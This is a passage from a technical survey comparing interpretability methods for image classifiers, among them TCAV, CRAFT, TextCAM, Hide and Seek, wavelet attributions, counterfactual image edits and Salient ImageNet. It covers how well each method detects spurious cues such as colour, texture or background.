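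$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92% for one pixel. For ten pixels that may change together, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A developer who already suspects a particular watermark needs far fewer, since they can test it by adding and removing it. Testing colour or texture this way still requires an edit that changes nothing else in the image.

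The theorems do not cover Grad-CAM, RISE, LIME or plain gradients, which are not both complete and linear, but this does not prove that those methods work. The gradient correctly detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, but that reveals little about what would happen if the watermark disappeared. The theorems also do not cover changes that go all the way to the baseline. The score is the exact effect of such a change in the one-pixel example, but not when two cues interact, as in the example of the robin's colour and texture.

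Trained networks may also be more regular than the worst case allows. The map-reading classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained had learned from many similar networks what reliance looks like, so its success doesn't contradict the theorem.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable, and complete (ordering every pair). The proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, uses the fact that equally accurate models can rely on different features. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label, and it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

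If colour and texture identify robins equally well, one training run may produce a network that uses colour and the next a network that uses texture. A faithful ranking of the two features then changes between runs, and a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of the networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* proposes averaging the scores over many models, which makes them more stable but leaves equally informative features tied. The average describes what training tends to produce, but a developer usually has to decide whether to release one particular network.

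## Methods that score concepts, frequencies or edited images

A saliency map gives each pixel a single score, so it cannot separate the effects of colour, texture and shape at that location. Several methods instead score a pattern of activity in a hidden layer, a level of detail in the image, or the effect of a deliberate edit. These methods still require someone to choose the concepts, the vocabulary or the image generator, and they cannot reveal a cue outside that choice.

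### Concepts named in advance

TCAV, which dates from 2017, starts with a concept that the user names. To test whether a network's "zebra" class depends on stripes, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes and finds the direction in a hidden layer that best separates the two groups. This direction $v$ is the concept activation vector. If $a$ stands for an image's activations in that layer and $h_c$ for the rest of the network, the sensitivity of the class to the concept is

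$$\nabla h_c(a) \cdot v$$

A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the score for "zebra". TCAV computes the share of zebra images with a positive value.

Because the vector is a direction and not a location in the image, it can in principle separate stripes from colour on the same pixels, but only if the example pictures separate them too. If all the striped examples are also black and white, the vector will mix the two properties. A worse problem is pictures that do not match their labels, which led Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, to discard 27 of the 170 concepts in one widely used set, including "beak" and "clock".

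The score also inherits the weaknesses of gradients. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRAFT* that it becomes noisier the farther the chosen layer is from the output. The main limitation for finding spurious cues is that people can test only the concepts they have already thought of.

### CRAFT step by step

CRAFT extracts concepts from a network's activations before anyone names them. For example, it can be used to investigate what a ResNet-50 uses to recognise chain saws.

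CRAFT first collects images that the network labels "chain saw", including those it labels wrongly, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the object. It then cuts the images into crops, enlarges each crop to full size and records the activations at one layer, averaged over all positions. This produces a table $A$ with a row for each crop and a column for each channel.

The second step breaks this table into a small number of recurring patterns by non-negative matrix factorisation:

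$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, a pattern of activity across the channels, and each row of $U$ gives how much of each concept is in one crop. Suppose there are three channels and two concepts, "engine" with the pattern $(2, 1, 0)$ and "blade" with the pattern $(0, 1, 3)$. A crop with activations $(4, 3, 3)$ then contains two units of engine and one of blade. Because no entry in $U$ or $W$ can be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out.

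A person then looks at the crops where each concept is strongest and decides what they have in common. For the chain saw, Fel and colleagues saw the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four are not parts of a chain saw, and nobody had to suggest them in advance.

A concept can be present without affecting the output, so the third step measures importance. CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, the expected share of the variance in $Y$ that remains when every other concept is held fixed:

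$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The two indices are 0.9 and 0.1 whether $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$ or $Y = 3M_1 - M_2$, so the index does not show whether vegetation counts for or against "chain saw". It does reveal some interactions that Shapley values do not. When two concepts each add half of the output, each has an index of 1/2. When both are needed ($Y = M_1 M_2$), each has an index of 4/7, and the total exceeds 1. But the index is also 4/7 when either concept is enough ($Y = M_1 + M_2 - M_1 M_2$), so a total above 1 shows that the concepts interact but not how.

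CRAFT's last step locates each concept in an image. It calculates how the amount of the concept would change with each pixel and uses this in a standard attribution method such as Grad-CAM. This produces a separate saliency map for each concept, with the usual limits on resolution.

If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT can split it into narrower concepts by taking the 10% of crops where it is most present and factorising them again at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues showed volunteers a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the original concept or the narrower one. Experts and non-experts both chose the narrower one about three quarters of the time.

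### What the extracted concepts recover

In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap does not show why. CRAFT's two most influential concepts were dirt and what Fel and colleagues took to be ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow. The explanation is convincing, but "ski trousers" is a human interpretation of a set of crops. The network may have responded to the puffy texture, the pale colour or the shape of the legs. The factorisation can separate these only if they vary independently in the crops, so if every pair of trousers is both pale and puffy, a single concept will cover both.

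Fel and colleagues tested the importance scores by adding or removing concepts in order of importance and recording the network's output. On more than 100,000 images, the output changed faster with the Sobol indices than with TCAV scores. They also repeated the prediction test with huskies, leaves and foxes. In this test, a utility above 1 means that the explanations helped. CRAFT scored 1.53 on the huskies, compared with 1.34 for the best saliency method. On the leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15 and the best saliency method 1.13. On the foxes, where saliency maps had failed, CRAFT did not help either, scoring 0.87.

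Researchers can also test whether a network uses the extracted concepts. If six crops show what a network uses to recognise a basketball, the network should classify an image assembled from them as a basketball. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, ran this test for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method weights the activations by attribution before factorising them into six concepts. They found the closest matching crop for each concept and stacked the six crops into one picture. In the harder version of the test, every crop had to come from an image that the network assigned to another class. The crops for "basketball" came from images labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball.

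| Network and layer | Class recovered, any crops | Class recovered, crops from other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50, earlier layer | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 72.8% | 42.9% |

Guessing would succeed once in a thousand times, so 71% is strong evidence that the crops contain something the network uses. The test doesn't show that all six crops matter, since one or two might account for most of the success. The crops were also larger at the last layer (74 pixels across instead of 32), which may explain part of that layer's advantage.

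The picture assembled for the Alaskan malamute got a probability of only 0.14 for that breed and 0.37 for Eskimo dog, so the concepts seem to have described sled dogs in general. When Herdt and Otero Baguer extracted concepts that distinguish the malamute from the Siberian husky, the malamute probability rose to 0.50. Finer-CAM also compares similar classes, but it scores pixels instead of concepts.

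### Splitting a map by channel

LRP computes a relevance score for every hidden unit on its way back to the pixels, and the finished map adds all of these paths together. Concept Relevance Propagation keeps them apart. As *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes, it conditions the backward pass on one channel of a hidden layer. It can do this by setting the relevance of the other channels in that layer to zero and continuing as usual. Each step of the LRP rule is linear in the relevance that arrives from above, so the maps $R^{(k)}$ for the separate channels add up to the original map:

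$$R = \sum_k R^{(k)}$$

In the earlier example of a dog's head and back, with one detector for floppy ears and another for fur, this recovers each detector's contribution in each region, four in all, instead of only the totals. If one channel responded to red and another to feather texture, a robin's breast would get a separate score for each.

The two maps would still look alike because both would cover the breast, so telling them apart requires knowing what each channel responds to. The method assumes that channels, especially in higher layers, encode distinct concepts that people can understand. If a channel responds to several unrelated things, its map mixes them again. CRAFT's factorisation allows for concepts spread over many channels, but the concepts it finds depend on which crops it analysed.

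### Labels in words

TextCAM tries to automate the naming. For each channel, Zhao and colleagues select the training images that activate it most and least, and encode them with CLIP, which places images and text in a common space. They then calculate the direction $p_j$ in this space that best separates the two groups. To explain one prediction, they add up the directions of all the channels, each weighted by its activation $a_j$ in the image and its class activation weight $w_j^c$:

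$$T_c = \sum_j w_j^c\, a_j\, p_j$$

Finally, an optimiser searches a prepared vocabulary for a few words whose CLIP vectors combine to approximate $T_c$, with a penalty for choosing near-synonyms. Grouping channels by word also gives each word its own map. In a photograph of an egret, the maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlighted different regions.

The words may describe the images as CLIP encodes them rather than the property that activates the channel. If a channel responds only to red, and most red things in the training images are tomatoes, most images that activate it will also show something round. "Round" could then appear in the explanation even if the network ignores shape. Explanations also can't include a cue that is missing from the vocabulary, which Zhao and colleagues compiled with ChatGPT for ImageNet.

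TextCAM chose the right word every time, from a list of only six, for the colour and shape classifiers whose Grad-CAM maps matched. A larger test used 590 words for colour, texture and shape. TextCAM assigned mostly shape words to networks trained on sketches and quick drawings, and more colour words to a network trained on clip art. Zhao and colleagues consider this a sign of faithfulness, but sketches contain little colour, so a method that described the pictures without using the network might give the same result.

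Their experiment with a biased shape classifier is more informative. After they switched off the features carrying the most colour information, TextCAM's words shifted from colour towards shape. Because the pictures were unchanged, the shift can't come from CLIP alone. However, it was partly guaranteed, because a separate colour classifier had picked the features and a feature that is switched off adds nothing to $T_c$.

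### Hiding a named concept

Hide and Seek tests a concept that the user names by hiding it in images, and needs only the classifier's output. If the user enters "smiling", SigLIP, another model trained on images and text, retrieves the 50 images that best match the word and scores each patch of those images by its similarity to the concept. Hide and Seek then hides the patches that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, usually about 7% of the image. The score for one image is the resulting drop in the classifier's probability.

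The method of Tokas and colleagues hides a patch in one of seven ways, including blur, noise and plain colours. It chooses the one whose effect, as encoded by SigLIP, best matches removing the concept. One option replaces each colour with its complement but keeps the edges and texture, so the method can sometimes test colour separately. A black or white patch removes colour, edges and texture together, as in ordinary occlusion.

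The overall score is the average of the drops divided by their standard deviation. The division is meant to demote concepts with noisy results, but it can also demote a strong cue that matters in only some images. A concept that lowers the probability by 0.4 in half of the images and by nothing in the rest has an average drop of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so it scores 1. A concept with a negligible average drop of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 2 and ranks above it.

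To test the rankings against attributions they could treat as known, the researchers blacked out each concept, using outlines of the relevant regions, and measured the average drop. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and these drops, for classifiers of faces and of everyday scenes. The third method, a post-hoc concept bottleneck, trains a simple model to imitate the classifier from a list of concepts and uses that model's weights as scores.

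| Method | Faces, ResNet-18 | Faces, ViT | Faces, ConvNeXt | Scenes, ResNet-18 | Scenes, ViT | Scenes, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| TCAV | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Concept bottleneck with SigLIP | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Hide and Seek did best throughout, but its agreement with the reference scores was modest for scenes, and the comparison favours it because those scores also come from masking. Tokas and colleagues therefore added a test with a planted cue. They put a coloured block on between 0% and 100% of the training images, using a different colour for each class. As the block becomes more common, a classifier should rely less on real concepts, and their scores should fall. Hide and Seek's scores followed this decline closely, with correlations of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for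 scenes, while TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42. But the block was not on the list of concepts, so a user with a clean classifier for comparison could tell from the falling scores that something was wrong, but not that the block was the cause.

The results also depend heavily on the labelling model. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP lowered the agreement for the ResNet-18 face classifier from 0.62 to 0.24, or to 0.41 with the settings that suited CLIP best. These models can give similar vectors to different concepts, such as "baldness" and "male", and the method then hides the wrong region. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't score lighting or any other concept that has no specific location in the image.

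### Scale and detail

Wavelet methods use a wavelet transform, which rewrites an image as a very coarse version plus layers of increasingly fine detail. Each coefficient has a position and a scale. For a row of two pixels, the simplest transform stores their average $a = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and half their difference $d = (x_1 - x_2)/2$.

This is enough to separate two classifiers that a pixel map cannot. Let one measure brightness, $x_1 + x_2 = 2a$, and the other contrast, $x_1 - x_2 = 2d$. For a white pixel beside a black one, $x = (1, 0)$, multiplying the gradient by the input gives these scores:

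| Classifier | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to trained networks with the wavelet attribution method (WAM). WAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each wavelet coefficient and smooths the result as in SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. For a photograph of an elephant, it gives separate maps for the fine texture of the trunk and ears, their contours and the coarse edges.

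On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Kasmi and colleagues added or removed the highest-scoring features first and recorded an EfficientNet's confidence. WAM scored 0.447 for adding (higher is better) and 0.049 for removing (lower is better), while Grad-CAM scored 0.364 and 0.303. Their comparison of an ordinary ResNet with three adversarially trained ones is more useful as a check. WAM showed that the ordinary network relied more on fine detail, which agrees with earlier studies that filtered frequencies out of the images.

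CartoonX, from Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, looks for the simplest image that preserves the classifier's output. It multiplies the wavelet coefficients $h$ by a mask $s$ with values between 0 and 1 and fills in the remainder with random noise $v$ of the appropriate scale. With $f$ the inverse transform, $\Phi$ the classifier's output and $d$ a measure of how much that output changes, it minimises

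$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[ d\big(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(f(s \odot h + (1-s) \odot v))\big) \Big] + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1$$

The second term penalizes every coefficient that is kept. Fine detail requires more coefficients than smooth areas do, so the method keeps detail only where the classifier needs it. Kolek and colleagues stress that the result is not a heatmap. A blurred area means that its details were unnecessary, not that the classifier ignored the area.

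Kolek and colleagues used CartoonX to study a network's mistakes. The network had labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper", and the simplified image looked like a man holding a baby. It had also labelled a man in a striped sweater as "screw", and the stripes that remained resembled a screw's thread. These interpretations came from people who already knew which wrong label the network had given, and Kolek and colleagues also show cases where the result made no sense. In a test on 100 images, CartoonX preserved the output with a smaller share of its coefficients than the pixel methods needed. It took 45 seconds per image, compared with half a second for Integrated Gradients.

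Wavelets separate an image by scale, which only partly matches the properties people care about. For example, a feather's texture and the sharp outline of a wing both appear as fine detail. CartoonX can't isolate colour, because each mask value covers all three colour channels and the result is shown in grey. The approach looks more promising for blur and compression, which change fine detail across the whole frame. A pixel map can't outline a change that covers the whole frame, but totalling the mask values at each scale doesn't require an outline. Training a network with a planted blur would test this directly.

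### Editing the image

A counterfactual image is meant to differ from the original in only one property. An image generator makes the edit, so the quality of the explanation is limited by how well the generator can change that property without changing others.

StylEx, which *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced, trains the generator for the classifier it has to explain. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. A generator trained in this way alone might never learn to represent a subtle sign of disease that the classifier uses. StylEx therefore gives the generator the classifier output that the new image should produce. It also penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original image $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$:

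$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, C(x') \,\Vert\, C(x) \,\big]$$

This encourages the generator's internal style settings to include properties that affect the classifier. Changing one setting at a time then shows how it affects the image and the classifier's output, without anyone having to name the property first.

Counterfactual alignment, the method of Cohen and colleagues, keeps the generator separate, so that one generator can serve many classifiers. An encoder compresses the image into a code $z$, and a decoder $D$ turns codes back into images. To lower the output of a classifier $f_b$, the method moves the code against the gradient:

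$$z_\lambda = z - \lambda\, \frac{\partial f_b(D(z))}{\partial z}$$

The step $\lambda$ grows until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. Other classifiers then measure what else changed. For another classifier $f_1$, the relative change is

$$\frac{f_1(D(z_\lambda)) - f_1(D(z))}{f_b(D(z_\lambda)) - f_b(D(z))}$$

A value near 1 means that the two outputs fall together, and a value near −1 means that one rises as the other falls.

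To test the measure, Cohen and colleagues built a cue into a "smiling" classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier. In their example, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed in the edited face. The measure's results can also differ from the correlations in the data. Labels for "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated, but lowering one output barely affected the other. The "smiling" output fell by 0.29 for every 1.0 that "pointy nose" fell, although their labels were only weakly correlated.

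Another experiment used networks trained on waterbirds that usually appeared over water and land birds that usually appeared over land. Training with GroupDRO, a method meant to reduce reliance on such backgrounds, lowered the relative change for a "water" classifier from 0.35 to 0.25. The network's score for ranking waterbirds above land birds in a test set rose from 0.69 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. With a second method, the relative change rose to 0.42 and the ranking score fell to 0.65. The two measures moved in opposite directions, as expected, but three networks are too few to establish a rule.

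### When an edit changes several things

When Cohen and colleagues lowered the output of a "heavy makeup" classifier, the lips became smaller. After they corrected the classifier for its use of lip size, the edit left the lips alone but still changed the skin colour, the eyebrows and how far the mouth was open. For small changes, the effect on the score is roughly a sum over all the properties $p_k$ that changed:

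$$\Delta S \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial p_k}\, \Delta p_k$$

The experimenter can't tell from the edited image alone why the eyebrows changed. The classifier may use them, or the generator may tend to change them along with makeup because makeup and shaped eyebrows go together in its training images. StylEx reduces this problem by changing single settings, but one setting can control more than one property.

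A generator can also be unable to make the relevant change. For birds, Cohen and colleagues used a generator trained on a very broad collection of photographs, and it had difficulty altering the birds' features. A cue that the generator can't reproduce will never appear in an edit, so its absence is weak evidence that the network ignores it. Changing the pixels directly, without a generator, can also miss a cue. When they tried this on a face, small swirls appeared that lowered the "smiling" output, but the built-in eyebrow cue remained undetected.

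The classifiers that measure the edits can also mislead. Suppose a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both give low outputs on beaches. An edit that moves a cow to a beach lowers both outputs, so the classifiers agree by this measure, although both are responding to the beach rather than the animal. Looking at the edited picture would expose this, but people sometimes misread such pictures. In the user study with Peeky and Stretchy, slight changes to the background misled some participants.

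### Features that people label

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to judge a network's internal features instead of its saliency maps. They took the features from the last layer before the class scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because such networks tend to have features that are easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they chose the five features that contributed most to the class score, calculating each contribution as the feature's average activation times its weight.

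Five workers judged each of the 1,160 features. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature. The altered versions can show what a feature responds to when the heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, but strengthening the feature changed the wires. The workers classed a feature as core if it was part of the object and as spurious if it belonged to something else or to the background. They judged 160 features spurious, across 93 classes. For the space bar, miniskirt and seat belt classes, they judged all five features spurious.

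Singla and Feizi then used each feature's heatmap as a mask on the 65 images of the class that activated it most. A second group of workers confirmed that the highlights still showed the same thing at the bottom of that range for 152 of the 160 spurious features. This turned a few thousand judgements into masks for 52,521 images, which can be used to test any network. The test adds random noise $z$ to an image in proportion to the mask $m$:

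$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Singla and Feizi chose noise over a black fill because noise leaves the content recognisable. For the class "drake", a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the clean images. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding it to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. Masks of different sizes add different amounts of noise, but the results were broadly similar when they equalised the amounts.

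The drake is an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes, adding noise to some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than adding noise to some core feature did. This criterion is easy to meet because it can compare the spurious feature with the largest drop to the core feature with the smallest. Averaged over classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

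The features also come from an adversarially trained network rather than the networks under test. If an ordinary network relies on something the adversarially trained one never learned, no mask will cover it. Singla and Feizi note that the approach may miss cues without a location, such as gender. Their noise test also affects every property of a region at once.

### Comparing the requirements

| Approach | Needed beforehand | Colour, texture and shape on the same pixels | Main validation |
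|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors (TCAV) | A named concept and example images | Separable if the examples vary one at a time | Weak agreement with masking in the tests by Tokas and colleagues |
| Extracted concepts (CRAFT) | Images of the class; people interpret the result | Separable if they vary independently in the crops | Removal of concepts, user predictions |
| Words for channels (TextCAM) | A vocabulary and a labelling model | Separated in a test with six words | Classifiers with a known property |
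| Masking by name (Hide and Seek) | A named concept and a labelling model | Colour sometimes, through the choice of fill | Masking with known outlines, planted block |
| Wavelets (CartoonX, WAM) | Nothing specific to the cue | Fine detail from coarse, but not texture from sharp edges | Adding and removing coefficients, known effects of adversarial training |
| Edited images (counterfactual alignment) | A suitable generator and other classifiers | Separable if the generator can change them separately | Built-in eyebrow cue |
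| Labelled features (Salient ImageNet) | People to judge the features | Sometimes visible to the judges, but not separated by the noise test | Second group of judges, noise on masked regions |

Methods that can find an unexpected cue usually leave a person to judge what the cue is, while methods that test a precise property need someone to suggest that property first. The two kinds therefore work best in sequence. For example, CRAFT might show that a robin classifier depends on crops of red breasts, and edits that change only the colour or only the feathers could then show which of the two matters.

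These methods are least well validated for attributes that occupy the same part of an image. The eyebrows, the coloured block and the water around the drake each occupy a separate region, so an ordinary saliency map might also have found them. Of the tests in the table, only TextCAM's used classifiers known to rely on different properties of the same object, and those were simple classifiers of plain rendered shapes.
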